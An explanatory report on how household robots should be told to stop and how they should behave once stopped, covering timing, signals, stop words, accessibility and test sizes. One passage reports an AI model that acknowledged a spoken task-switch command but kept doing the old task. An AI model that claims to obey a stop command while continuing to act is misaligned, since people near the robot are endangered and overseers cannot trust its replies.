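Most of the delay came from the mechanical stop, which took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds. Detection and evaluation together took at most 61 milliseconds, the radio link usually 30 to 39, and reception on the robot 5 to 20. The team's worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds assumes the usual radio delay. If the message is lost and the timer runs to its limit of 192 milliseconds, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds.

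The team then cut communication in four different ways, three times each. In all twelve trials the robot reached a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one stop out of five would still have about a 7% chance of passing all twelve trials. The delay also matters because a person can cover 2.1 m in 1.3 seconds at 1.6 m/s, the walking speed assumed in ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards. A humanoid at home would therefore have to begin stopping while the person was still at least that far away.

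Ding and colleagues also explain why the stopping time varies. With both feet down, the robot can slow quickly. With one foot in the air, it generally has to put that foot down before it can stand still. A safety distance must therefore allow for the point in the stride where stopping takes longest. The fastest possible stop is not always the safest, because braking too hard can push the robot beyond the point where it can recover its balance.

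The team did not claim certification for the whole chain. They compared it with a Siemens emergency stop that cuts the power with two monitored switches. Those switches have a dangerous failure rate of about 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the complete Siemens chain has a rate of about 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets PL e. Instead of such switches, the humanoid has the stop-message software and the maker's balancing software, running on a computer that isn't safety-rated. Nobody has established a dangerous failure rate for either. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap" because the usual methods are based on the assumption that a machine is safe once it has no power.

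The stop category is unsettled too. The team tentatively compares the stop to category 1. That comparison seems too favorable, because a robot that stays standing under power fits the description of category 2, and the study does not establish when the power would go off. The trials also left out much of what happens in use. The team had planned tests in which people pressed the button while the robot was walking or handling the cube, but it left the stopping-distance and false-stop results to a later study. It also warned that interrupting the robot while it handles an object may leave the object in an uncertain position, which would be more dangerous with a hot pan than with a one-inch cube.

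### Safe-stoppability: can the robot stop from here?

Even a reliable stopping routine can fail if the robot starts it from certain postures. In a fall that Wen reconstructed from videos, the body lurched sideways about 1.2 seconds after a foot first slipped, which is roughly as long as the G1 needs to stop. A robot that has begun to slip when someone shouts may not have time to reach a standing position.

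*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines the safe-stoppability of a robot's state as the probability that a fixed stopping routine, started from that state, will succeed. The state includes the robot's posture and how fast each part is moving. The routine might consist of putting both feet down and bringing the arms to a set position. It succeeds if the robot reaches a stable stand within a time limit without falling, hitting anything forbidden or exceeding a joint's limits. Because floors and motors vary, the same starting state can lead to different results, so measuring the probability requires repeated tests.

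In symbols, let x be the state when the command arrives, S the set of safe states, and G the set of acceptable final stands, which lies inside S. The routine has a maximum time Tₘₐₓ. Then:

V(x) = Pr[ for some T ≤ Tₘₐₓ, x_T is in G, and x_t is in S for every t from 0 to T | x₀ = x ]

This is a "reach-avoid" condition, because the robot must reach G and avoid leaving S on the way. A robot that falls has failed even if it gets back up and stands. A designer picks a threshold, α, and counts a state as stoppable if V(x) is at least α. Suppose α is 0.99 and the robot ends upright in 970 of 1,000 simulated stops from one posture. V is then about 0.97, so the posture doesn't qualify. A better stopping routine could make the same posture acceptable, because V depends on both the posture and the routine.

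Because a robot cannot run a thousand simulations mid-step, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens trained a neural network to estimate V from the current state. They recorded a G1 taking an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it and releasing it. They loaded moments from those recordings into a simulator, triggered the stopping routine at each one and noted whether the routine succeeded. After each round of training, they sampled more densely around states where the network's estimates had been poor. The resulting monitor could warn of an unsafe state or start a stop before the robot entered one.

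In the evenly sampled simulation data, the stopping routine failed when started from about 28% of the sampled moments. Most of these failures weren't falls. Typically, the legs stayed still but the upper body hit something while moving to the final pose, because the routine didn't account for the robot's surroundings. In a home, the robot could hit the person who told it to stop. A household robot's stopping routine therefore needs to account for where people are, or at least keep the robot's arms close to its body.

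With 7,339 targeted samples, the monitor recognised 87.9% of the unsafe states in simulation, against 78.3% for a monitor trained on a similar number of evenly spaced samples. On recordings from five new runs of the real robot, it recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states but only 70.0% of the safe ones. If it controlled the robot, it would wrongly classify three in ten safe states as unsafe. The safe and unsafe labels for those runs came from replaying the robot's recorded states in the simulator, so the results do not show that the physical robot would have survived each stop.

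The monitor detected 88.8% of unsafe states within the default range of simulated friction, but only 74.7% when friction rose beyond it. On a grippier floor, the robot's feet no longer slip slightly as it brakes, so it can tip over them. A household robot may cross rugs, rubber mats and wet tiles within a few steps.

At its most cautious setting, the monitor recognised 99.38% of unsafe states in simulation but also rejected 38% of safe ones. A score on simulated postures is not a rate of dangerous failures per hour, so it does not support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that a rate above 99% satisfies the requirements of SIL 2. Five months later, Ding and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the monitor, took the more defensible position that a data-driven monitor of this kind does not by itself provide a certifiable argument.

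*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (September 2026) addresses what a robot should do when it can no longer stop safely. It presents Safe-Stop, which combines a learned stopping routine with two estimators of whether a stop is feasible. One is trained on the outcomes of the routine's stops. The other uses a Hamilton–Jacobi calculation, which works backwards through the robot's physical states to estimate whether it can still reach safety. The robot commits to the stop only if both estimators indicate that it is feasible. Otherwise it switches to damping, in which the joints resist movement as the robot goes down.

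The routine and the estimators do not depend on what the robot was doing before the command, so they work on new tasks without retraining. This would suit a household robot that does many chores. The approach also gives drafters of a standard a useful structure, with a balanced stand as the normal result and a fall softened by damping as the fallback. But damping does not control where the robot falls, so the fallback is safe only if nobody is in the way. A home version would also need to estimate where people are.

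Even with better monitors, someone has to decide how much testing is enough. Prather and Keller's study group argues that failures per hour are a poor measure of balance, because a robot can fall even when every component is working. The group prefers success rates in defined tasks and conditions, and it found no published standard test methods for humanoids. To show with 95% confidence that a robot stays up in at least 99.9% of stops, a laboratory would need about 3,000 stops in a row without a fall. Those stops would have to cover different floors, loads and moments in the stride, and the maker would arguably have to repeat them after updating the balancing software. Simulation can provide that many stops, but only physical trials can show whether it models surfaces such as carpet accurately.

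### What else has to stop

When someone tells a robot to stop, it may be doing things besides moving, and some of them should continue. *From Companion to Guardian* (Meng, Sandoval and colleagues, 2026) describes an emergency helper for older people built around a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. If the system detects a possible fall or similar signs of trouble, it asks "Are you okay?" and waits 20 to 60 seconds, depending on the evidence. If the person doesn't confirm that they are safe, it sounds an alarm and sends alerts.

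In this system the word "stop" halts the robot's movement at once in any mode, but the alarm and alerts continue, so a frightened person on the floor can keep the robot away without cancelling the call for help. Ending the emergency takes two "reset" commands within ten seconds. The researchers demonstrated the stop command on video but did not include it in their 105 automated trials or 25 staged physical trials, so its reliability is unknown.

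A common stop command should make the same division. It should halt travel, moving limbs, blades, heaters and anything else on the robot that could injure someone. Balance, grip, sensors, warning lights and calls for help should keep running, because people may be worse off without them. Stopping the robot may not turn off appliances it has switched on. If it has lit the hob and then stops while holding the pan, the flame keeps burning. A rule for robots probably cannot make every hob respond to the stop command, but it could require the robot to announce what it has left on.

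### A model requirement

A rule that demanded category 0 or 1 from every household robot would leave the frail man depending on brakes and locks that his robot may not have. A rule that demanded category 2 would add pointless complexity to the vacuum. It makes more sense to state the outcome and let the maker choose how to achieve it. A draft clause could read:

> On receiving the common stop command, a household robot shall meet the following requirements without further human action. It shall end its travel and all other hazardous movement within 1 second. It shall not increase its force on any person, and within 0.5 seconds it shall reduce any force not needed to support that person to below the limit for that part of the body. It shall not fall, or let any part of itself fall, onto a person. It shall keep hold of any load, and keep supporting any person whose weight it carries, until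 someone takes over or it can set the load or person down safely. The robot may make only the movements needed to meet these requirements. It shall hold the resulting state until reset, and shall reach a state that needs no power before its battery runs out. Alarms and calls for help shall continue.

The times are starting points for a committee to debate. They run from when the robot receives the command and exclude the delay in recognising a shout or gesture, which needs a separate limit.

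The robot vacuum complies with the clause by cutting its power. Its motors and brakes need no changes, so its maker would pay only for whatever receives the stop command.

The clause limits force as well as movement so that the arm pressing on a person would fail if it merely froze. A laboratory could check this by having the arm press on a force gauge and then sending the stop command. Setting the limits is harder. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that work beside people, has limits based on the onset of pain, but it covers single arms on fixed or stable bases. According to Prather and Keller, suitable limits for humanoids are still unknown.

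**The humanoid in mid-step** would narrowly miss the time limit. The slowest stop in Ding and colleagues' timing figures for their G1 takes 1.02 seconds, including reception on the robot. A maker could probably fix that by having the robot walk more slowly indoors. The ban on falling onto people is harder to verify, because no finite number of tests can prove that a robot will never do it. The accompanying test standard would need to set a pass rate and specify how many stops to test, on which floors and at which moments in the stride. It should also include cases where a safe stand is impossible, to check that the robot falls away from a dummy.

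**The robot carrying boiling water** could travel at 1.5 m/s, stop smoothly in exactly 1 second without spilling, and still hit a child sitting 50 cm away. The first requirement in the draft therefore needs to limit stopping distance as well as time. Adding "and within 0.5 m" would limit a robot that brakes evenly over a full second to 1 m/s, and a robot with a full pan would probably have to go slower still. "Keep hold of any load" should also say that hot liquid must not spill onto anyone, since a robot can grip a pan firmly while tipping it.

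The robot holding the frail man can pass either by keeping its power on or by using mechanical locks that carry his weight. The first option is a category 2 stop, so a robot standard would have to explicitly allow it. The battery also needs enough reserve to lower him, because the robot cannot hold him indefinitely. If no helper comes, the robot will have to move him to the bed, a chair or the floor while it still has power, even though its last command was to stop.

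## Choosing the signal a person gives

Once drafters have settled what a stopped robot must do, they have to decide how a person signals it to stop. The options are a spoken word, a hand gesture, a touch or push on the robot's body, a button fixed to the robot, a button that someone carries, and a phone app. None of them works for everybody, and drafters get little guidance from current products because manufacturers have chosen such different methods.

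### How people stop robots now

EEVE's *How can I make my robot stop?*, a support page for its Willow robot, gives owners three methods. They can tap an icon in the app, lay the robot on its side, or cover the whole camera by placing a hand on the screen in one smooth movement. EEVE says laying the robot on its side is the most certain method. Covering the camera can fail. For example, if Willow is docking, it may leave again straight afterwards. A visitor without instructions might well tip over a small robot but would be unlikely to think of covering its camera.

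NAO, a small humanoid more common in classrooms than in homes, has a button on its chest. According to the *NAO EVOLUTION Safety Manual*, in an emergency a person should pick the robot up by the chest, even if it is still moving, and hold the button for nine seconds to force it off. Pressing the button twice removes the stiffness from the motors.

The owner of a Unitree R1, a larger humanoid, stops it by holding down L2 and B on the remote for more than five seconds, according to the reseller MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree R1*. The robot then goes into damping and gradually lowers itself to the ground. The long press presumably prevents accidental collapses, but a robot walking at 1.4 m/s would cover 7 m in five seconds. MYBOTSHOP's *R1 User Manual* tells owners to learn the procedure before switching the robot on and to keep untrained people from operating it. That is sensible advice for a hobbyist,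 but it leaves a visitor with no way to stop the robot.

NEO is the clearest example of a humanoid robot sold for home use. 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists a voice interface, a phone app, remote control and four microphones, and says the robot responds to gestures and expressions. It lists a soft body and joints that cannot pinch as safety features, but no emergency stop control. Shouting "stop" may work, since owners can use all the robot's features by voice, but the page doesn't specify a stop word, how far away it would work, or how quickly the robot would respond.

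Even robots with a dedicated stop control can be confusing. On the remote for MagicLab's humanoid, the operator makes an emergency stop by pushing a lever to the far left. The instructions warn operators not to move that lever directly to the far left while the robot is walking, so people must learn to avoid in normal use the movement they need in an emergency. FFTAI's *After Operation Completion* describes separate buttons for the GR-1 humanoid, a "Stand" button that pauses the robot and another that makes the emergency stop.

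### Five signals compared

The answers in the table describe each signal as an ordinary robot might implement it. Some depend on the design, and better sensors could improve several of them.

| Question | Spoken word | Hand gesture | Touch or push | Fixed button | Carried button or app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a stranger guess it? | Yes, if the robot knows her language | Probably, for a raised palm | Probably | Yes, if she can see it | Only if someone hands her the button |
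| Does it work at a distance? | Across a room | Within the camera's view | No | No | Yes, within range |
| In the dark? | Yes | Only with a suitable sensor | Yes | If it is lit or easy to feel | Yes, if it is to hand |
| In noise? | Poorly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| With full hands? | Yes | No | With a hip or elbow | Perhaps with an elbow | Rarely |
| For a child? | If the robot understands children's speech | If the child knows it | Yes, but close to the danger | If it is low enough | Rarely |
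| For a deaf person? | Only if she speaks and the robot understands her | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| For someone who cannot speak? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| For someone who cannot move? | Yes, if he can speak | No | No | No | Only through an adapted switch |
| Without a network? | If recognition runs on the robot | If recognition runs on the robot | Yes | Yes | A direct radio link does; an app may not |

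A fixed button has the fewest technical problems, but people need to find it. NAO's button is on its chest, while the emergency button on the four-legged RBQ is on the rear. Rainbow Robotics tells RBQ users to allow up to about 1 m for the robot to stop on flat ground, so someone who runs round to press the button may still be too late. In *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), a study of robot arms that people steer with their eyes, one participant complained that the emergency stop was poorly positioned. A tall robot probably needs a button on both sides.

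Touch helps a person who is already in contact with the robot. *Implementation of a Sponge-Based Flexible Electronic Skin for Safe Human–Robot Interaction* describes a robot arm fitted with pressure sensors. The arm slowed when someone pressed it with 1 to 5 newtons and stopped above 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a litre of water. *Stretchable, Flexible, Scalable Smart Skin Sensors for Robotic Position and Force Estimation* describes a sensor skin connected directly to an industrial robot's emergency stop circuit, so that any contact triggered it. Researchers ran the test 20 times with an artificial finger and 20 times with a person's arm. But the robot approached the finger at 3 mm/s, and a home robot may travel 500 times as fast.

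Touch is also ambiguous. *FMG- and RNN-Based Estimation of Motor Intention of Upper-Limb Motion* describes a worker packing boxes beside a robot arm. If the worker deliberately grabs the arm, it should stop and release its brakes so that the worker can reposition it. If the worker bumps it by accident, it should either stop or move out of the way and carry on. People at home will touch a robot constantly as they take plates from it or lean on it, so making every touch an emergency stop would be unbearable. A hard push could also topple a humanoid. It makes more sense to treat an unexpected push as grounds for a protective stop.

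A raised palm works in noise and needs no shared language, although in Greece an open palm thrust at someone is an insult. The robot must have the person in view, and gesture recognition does not yet meet the requirements for a safety function. *Predictive fatigue-aware human-robot collaboration* describes a robot arm that stops at a gesture, but states that this function uses sensing and control that are not safety-rated and is not equivalent to a certified stop.

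Carried controls have the longest range, though it varies widely. Unitree's *Go1 User Manual* (2021) tells owners to use the robot's emergency remote within 10 m, with no obstruction or electromagnetic interference, so they may not be able to rely on it from the next room. Unitree's *R3-1 Remote Control User Manual* (2024) gives a range of more than 100 m in the open for the company's later general-purpose remote. Each Go1 emergency remote works with only one robot, so a visitor could not use her own remote to stop her host's robot.

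### What people do when a robot frightens them

A good signal should be close to what a frightened person does anyway. Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) studied the involuntary movements people make when a robot startles them in *Expectable Motion Unit*. Twenty-nine participants answered a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm moved nearby. The arm occasionally approached at 0.25 to 1 m/s and stopped 0 to 25 cm from the tablet's edge. Two people then checked videos of the participants for signs of startle and surprise, including freezing, jerking the shoulders, and pulling the head or trunk away.

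Someone who freezes or recoils will have trouble making a clear gesture or reaching for a button on the robot. After the first approach, participants knew the arm would come towards them, so a real mishap at home could startle people more. The researchers studied faces, gaze and posture but not speech, so their results do not show whether people also cried out.

An incident in *Somatic Safety* (2025) suggests that the person in danger may not be the one who calls for the stop. The project put dancers who use prostheses beside robot arms, with a second person holding a red stop button for each arm. In a 40-second video, a dancer leans back on cushions while the team tests a robot's movement. The robot keeps moving, and the dancer draws both arms in and glances at the woman with the button. The man at the software console makes a concerned noise and stands up. Nine seconds after the dancer's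 first reaction, the robot arm comes close to the dancer's thigh and the woman presses the button. The description mentions no spoken command before the stop.

The dancer had good reason to leave the decision to the woman whose job was to stop the robot. A home has no one with that job, but someone across the room may see the danger first, as the visitor does. That person needs a signal that works at a distance.

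The robot's appearance will also affect how people try to stop it. Prather and Keller's study group surveyed fifty specialists and laypeople, many of whom thought that humanoids' appearance leads people to overestimate how much they sense and understand. A visitor would therefore probably speak to a humanoid before looking for a button. One respondent said a humanoid needs at least "the communication capability of a dog", which would be about enough for a stop command.

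None of these sources establishes which word a frightened person shouts. A standards committee could find out fairly cheaply by staging a harmless mishap and recording what people say first. With about 100 participants per language, it could estimate to within roughly ten percentage points the share who shout a particular word.

### What people mean by "stop"

The best evidence on the word itself comes from *Making Sense of Stop* (2021), which examined conversations between people and a robot in a remote building. The operators searched the building by giving the robot spoken orders from a workstation that showed a live map, text replies and still pictures. One experimenter interpreted the orders and another drove the robot with a joystick, but the operators believed it was autonomous.

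In 208 trials of twenty minutes each, the researchers analysed 132 uses of "stop" and sorted them by apparent purpose:

- **Halting movement**, with no sign that the operator was correcting an earlier order, accounted for 113 uses (86%).
- **Changing an instruction** accounted for 14 (11%). One operator stopped the robot and then repeated the order with a new direction. Others used the word to answer a question from the robot about how far to go, as in "until I tell you to stop".
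- **Starting afresh** with a different instruction accounted for 5 (4%).

These counts are rough because the researchers had to infer each operator's intention from context. The timing may be more useful for drafting a standard. Operators said 71 of the 132 (54%) while the robot was carrying out an order. Another 47 (36%) came before the robot had started, either in the original order, such as "Move forward to end of hallway, stop at wall", or while the two sides were clarifying it. The remaining 14 came after the robot had finished.

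The paper lists seven things a robot might do on hearing the word, including ending its movement, pausing and resuming later, ignoring the word as redundant, and asking what the person meant. A moving robot should halt before choosing among them. Halting at once would have suited all 71 uses during an order, including the 12 that led to a correction, and the robot could have decided what else to do while standing still.

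Uses of "stop" before a movement are harder to handle. If "stop at wall" triggered a full emergency stop, the robot would not set off until someone reset it. Operators said "stop" almost twice an hour on average, so a robot that treated every use as an emergency would need frequent resets. Requiring the word to stand alone would not fully solve the problem, because one operator halted the moving robot with "okay stop". A better rule would make a robot halt on any "stop" it hears while it is moving or about to move, unless the word is clearly part of a longer instruction.

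Nobody in these trials was in danger, and the operators were guiding a slow machine through an unfamiliar building, so the percentages can't predict what people will say in a kitchen emergency. They do show that people use "stop" in many everyday ways, even when they are speaking only to a robot.

### One international word or a list

"Stop" is the obvious candidate for a single international word. It is short, many languages have borrowed it, and it appears on road signs in many countries where people speak little English. A single word would also be the simplest to test, and travellers would not have to learn a new one. But small children and older people who speak only their own language are the least likely to know it, and some of them will spend more time near a household robot than anyone else.

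A list of stop words would let people use the word they already shout, such as *dur* in Turkish or *tomare* in Japanese. The robot would need to recognise every word on the list at all times, whatever language its owner chose in the app, because a Turkish grandmother visiting Berlin may shout in Turkish at a robot set to German.

Each extra word adds opportunities for a false trigger, which is a stop caused by something that was not a command. If a robot listened for 30 words and each caused one false trigger a year, the household would have one every twelve days. Some of the natural choices would do much worse than that:

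- Spanish *para* ("stop") also means "for", and is one of the commonest words in the language. The alternative, *alto*, also means "tall".
- German speakers use *halt* as a filler word, roughly like "just" in English.
- Mandarin *tíng* ("stop") differs from *tīng* ("listen") only in its tone.

Names and everyday phrases can also trigger the command by mistake. "Christophe" ends in a syllable very close to "stop", and "Sara" differs from *para* by one consonant. English speakers say "bus stop" and "non-stop", and parents often say "stop it" to children.

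An invented or rare word would avoid most of these problems. The committee could pick three or four syllables that sound like nothing common in any major language, so robots would seldom hear them by accident. But everyone would have to learn the word beforehand and remember it while frightened. If the visitor in the flat shouts "stop" and the robot is listening for a different word, it will fail to recognise a real command, which is called a miss.

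The choice therefore depends on how much harm each error does. A miss can injure someone, while the harm from a false trigger depends on what the robot does when it stops. Rainbow Robotics warns against using the RBQ's emergency button for everyday stopping, because unnecessary use can add risk by removing controlled stability. An everyday word would be a poor signal for a robot that slumps to the floor when it stops. If the robot instead stays balanced and keeps hold of its load, a false trigger wastes only some time, provided that restarting is easy.

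With that kind of stop, the instinctive word is better. Every robot that listens for speech should recognise "stop", plus one word for each language on an agreed list. National standards bodies could propose the words after recording what people in their countries shout, and a common test could rule out any that cause too many false triggers. Spanish speakers might get a repeated word or a short phrase. The list should start small, because removing a word people have learned would be worse than adding one later.

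### People who cannot shout or reach a button

A stop control can easily exclude the person who most needs it, as one home trial shows. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve days of testing in the home of a 39-year-old man with complete quadriplegia. He controlled a Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm, through fabric sleeves that picked up faint muscle signals from his forearms. He used the robot to drink from a cup, wipe his face and fetch an energy drink from another room.

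The robot's stop button was on its head, where a researcher or caregiver could press it but the man could not. A control error once brought the robot's arm and wrist into contact with his torso. The contact did not injure him. The robot was light, and limits on motor current stopped a joint when it met too much resistance. A stronger robot could have hurt him before anyone reached the button.

He did have other ways to stop the robot. A voice command could switch off gesture control. When the robot helped him drive between rooms, it followed the planned route only while he kept signalling, so he could stop it by relaxing his muscles. Engineers call this hold-to-run control. If the software could not reliably identify a signal, it treated the reading as rest, which is a good principle for any stop command. Hold-to-run does not help with a robot that is doing chores on its own, because nobody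 is signalling to it continuously.

An emergency stop based on the man's muscle signals would also have been unreliable. To avoid unintended movements, the system acted only when at least six of eleven successive readings agreed, which took roughly a quarter to half a second. The team retrained the software about twice a day, usually because a sleeve had shifted. After a sleepless night, the man appeared to miss several cues during training.

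Speech would suit him, but not everyone with a disability. The study group's report includes interviews with 12 people who are not engineers, and Prather and Keller's team concluded from them that humanoids must understand users with communication impairments, such as those caused by a stroke. Someone recovering from a stroke may slur the word or say a different one. A deaf person may not speak at all, or may speak in a way that a recogniser trained on hearing people fails to recognise.

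People with little movement already use other controls, such as the mouth-operated joysticks and breath-controlled sip-and-puff devices that Yang and colleagues mention. A robot that accepted a stop from any such switch would serve more people than one with a single special control built in. No signal is enough for someone who can neither speak nor work a switch, so their safety depends on the robot's own protective stops and on a person nearby.

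### A required set and what each part costs

A standard could begin with a marked button on every robot, which would fit ISO 13850 as it stands. A single short press should stop the robot, even without a network. On a robot vacuum, this could be an existing button with a standard symbol. A tall robot would need one button on the front and one on the back, at a height that a child or wheelchair user can reach. The parts are cheap, but the wiring and testing needed to make the button reliable cost more. Some makers will also dislike putting a red button on a product they have designed to look soft.

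**A spoken stop** should come next, for any robot heavy, strong or tall enough to cause serious injury. It is the only signal considered here that a stranger with full hands can use from across a room. Recognition has to run on the robot itself, so that the command still works when the internet connection fails. NEO already has four microphones and a powerful computer, so its maker would mostly pay for software and testing. The cost of hardware would matter more for the cheapest robots. An extra dollar for each of the roughly 34 million consumer robots sold in 2025 would have cost about $34 million, mostly for machines that can barely hurt anyone. Exempting robot vacuums would be tolerable, even if they keep cleaning after someone shouts "stop".

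A spoken stop command also reduces privacy, because the microphone must stay on whenever the robot can move. The standard could require the robot to detect the command without storing or sending the audio. False triggers will also annoy owners, and if they are frequent, owners will look for ways to turn the function off.

**An input for an outside switch** would let a person with quadriplegia stop the robot with a breath-operated control, or a deaf resident stop it with a button they carry. A socket for the switch costs little, but it is useless on a robot that moves around the house unless it is connected to a radio receiver, and makers would then have to agree on the radio message. Every robot with arms should have this input, because the people who depend most on such robots often cannot reach a button on one.

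**A raised palm** should be optional for now. Requiring it would mean putting a camera in every robot, and a forward-facing camera cannot see a person behind the robot. Drafters could define the gesture in the first edition so that all makers who offer one use the same movement. They could then require it on robots that already have cameras once tests show that it is reliable. Until then, a deaf visitor who isn't carrying a stop button would have to walk up to the robot to stop it.

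## Measuring whether a spoken or gestured stop is reliable enough

A standard that requires a spoken stop needs limits on how often a robot may miss the command, how often it may stop by mistake, and how long it may take to stop. Researchers have begun to measure all three on real robots, but their tests are too small to show that any of these robots would meet strict limits.

### From the shout to the brakes

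For the visitor's shout to stop the robot, a microphone must pick up the sound, a detector must find the stop word in it, software must decide to act, a stop request must reach the motor controller, and the robot must brake. If any step fails, the robot keeps moving.

The microphone has to pick up a voice from across the room while the robot's fans and gearboxes run a few centimetres away. *Lend me an Ear* (2026) describes a robot arm with 16 microphones on its joints. The researchers found no motor noise in the recordings while the arm was still, but people need a stop command when the robot is moving.

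Extra microphones greatly reduce the number of keywords missed in noise. In *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* (2025), a detector with one microphone missed 26.7% of keywords when the noise was ten times as powerful as the voice. Beamforming, which combines several microphones to favour sound from one direction, cut the misses to 0.8%, and noise cancellation cut them to 0.1%. When the noise was about 30 times as powerful as the voice, the detector missed 71.2% with one microphone, 13.5% with beamforming and 2.8% with noise cancellation. The beamforming results are a best case because they come from the best-scoring of several channels.

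Engineers call the next step keyword spotting. Smart speakers use it to detect their wake word, and *End-to-End Efficiency in Keyword Spotting* (2025) notes that the detection runs on the device to save time and protect privacy. The detector cuts the sound into short overlapping slices, reduces each to a pattern of frequencies, and scores how closely the last second or so matches the word. A score above a threshold counts as a detection. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false triggers, so a miss rate is of little use without the false-trigger rate at the same threshold.

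Some systems then check whether the speaker meant the word as a command. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) tested such a filter on a hard set of recordings, all of which a simpler system had misjudged. The filter blocked 39.9% of the accidental activations but also rejected 29.7% of the genuine requests. Missing that many requests may be acceptable for playing music, but a robot should treat a doubtful "stop" as a real one.

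The stop request can also arrive late or not at all. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), a hazard analysis for a robot that works beside patients, lists slow speech processing, a stalled user interface and an overloaded computer among the causes of delay. It recommends a high-priority, safety-rated channel with a maximum response time, and a sound or light to acknowledge the command, which would tell the person whether to repeat it.

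Braking comes last and, as on the humanoid in the Siemens study, can take longer than all the electronic steps together.

A gesture goes through the same steps, starting with a camera. Software has to find the person, locate the hand and match its position over several frames. Even with the person in clear view, it may mistake a reach towards a shelf for a signal.

Designers can reduce false triggers by requiring more evidence before the robot acts, but this delays its response or causes more misses. The robot in *Towards Reliable Underwater Diver-Robot Interaction* (2026) surfaced only after it had recognised the diver's signal continuously for 0.3 seconds. The researchers also replayed their recordings under a rule that the diver must make a "hold" gesture before giving a task command. This greatly reduced false triggers but caused more misses. A two-part signal is therefore better for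 starting a robot than for stopping one.

### A dedicated detector or the robot's AI model

Many new robots use a large AI model to turn speech such as "put the red cup in the sink" into actions. Using the same model to handle "stop" would usually be too slow. In *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026), the software waits for about half a second of silence, and a language model then takes about 1.3 seconds to interpret the words. In total, the robot takes about 2.6 seconds to move after the speech ends. The paper acknowledges that this is too slow for dodging obstacles by voice.

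A spoken stop can be slow even when it bypasses the AI planner, if the sound still has to travel to a distant server. Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues (2025), in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, gave a robot arm a spoken "stop" that skips the planner, but the arm still took 1.41 seconds on average to stop because an online service transcribed the speech. The Korean-speaking robot in *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) sends sound to an online recogniser in one-second chunks, so a word at the start of a chunk waits almost a second before any software examines it. That robot also requires the same 90% confidence for "stop" as for "start". A safer design would accept "stop" at a lower confidence.

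*VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) describes a better design for an arm mounted on a wheelchair. One AI model interprets the user's requests, a set of fixed rules checks them, and a second AI model moves the arm. "Stop" and "pause" bypass all three steps. A small detector continuously monitors audio for these words and sends them directly to the arm's controller, without a network connection. The arm stopped moving a median of 0.21 seconds after the end of the word.

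AI models are also harder to predict. The model controlling the robot in *VITA-E* (2025) obeyed all 30 spoken emergency stops in a test. In another 30 trials, someone told the robot to switch tasks, and in 2 of them it replied but carried on with the old task. If a model made that mistake with "stop", the robot might agree to stop but keep moving.

A dedicated detector does only one job, so the maker can test one version, freeze it and go on updating the AI model without repeating every test. The detector should run on its own processor with a direct wire to the safety controller, so that it would still work if the main computer crashed. Xiao and Cossovich's detector ran on a laptop, so their prototype has the short route but lacks the independent hardware. The AI model can still detect less obvious orders, such as "hold it, you're hurting me", provided that it can trigger a stop but not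 cancel one.

### How far the robot travels before it stops

The stopping distance has two parts, the distance covered before braking and the distance covered during it:

distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

As an illustration, suppose a robot is moving at 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², that saying "stop" takes about 0.4 seconds, and that detection, decision and the stop request take another 0.4. Braking then begins 0.8 seconds after the person starts speaking. The robot covers 0.80 m before it brakes and 0.25 m while braking, or 1.05 m in total. With a button that acts in 0.1 seconds, the total is 0.35 m.

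The figure for the button is realistic, since the longest usual delays between an emergency stop button and the humanoid's software add up to 0.11 seconds in the Siemens study by Ding and colleagues. But the comparison assumes the person already has a hand on the button. If she has to walk to it at 1.6 m/s, shouting stops the robot sooner whenever the button is more than about 1.1 m away.

In the brother's kitchen, the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s and the child is 3 m away. If the visitor takes half a second to react, the robot travels 0.75 m before she speaks, another 1.2 m before it starts to brake, and 0.56 m while braking. It stops about half a metre from the child. If a language model took 2.6 seconds to process the command, the robot would reach the child before it began to brake.

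Few researchers have measured the whole interval from the cue to the robot's standstill, including the person's reaction time. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so in *OpenZilo*, using a ring that contains microphones and a motion sensor. Ten laboratory members used the ring to stop a slow-moving robot with four wheeled legs, either by saying "stop" in Mandarin or by briefly moving the ring upwards. The median time was 2.18 seconds by voice and 1.24 seconds by gesture.

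Most of that gap came from the software. The voice stop took 1.32 seconds from the end of the word, while the gesture stop took 0.49 seconds from the end of the gesture. A general transcription model processed the speech, so a detector dedicated to the stop word might remove much of the difference. A quarter of the successful voice stops took more than 2.61 seconds, so a standard should limit the slowest times as well as the typical one.

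### How many trials it takes

A robot that obeys every stop command in a short test may still miss many in use. If its true miss rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, so after n trials without a miss, the tester can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3/n. A laboratory therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a miss to support a claim that the robot misses fewer than one command in 1,000. If the robot misses one command during testing, the laboratory needs about 4,700 trials in total.

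The table applies this method to the recent tests. The last column gives the highest failure rate compatible with each result at 95% confidence.

| Test | Successful stops | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sangchai and colleagues, speech | 3 of 3 (word recognised) | 63% |
| Xiao and Cossovich, speech | 20 of 20 | 14% |
| *VITA-E*, speech | 30 of 30 | 10% |
| Ding, Wang and colleagues, speech | 48 of 50 | 12% |
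| Ding, Wang and colleagues, ring gesture | 46 of 50 | 17% |

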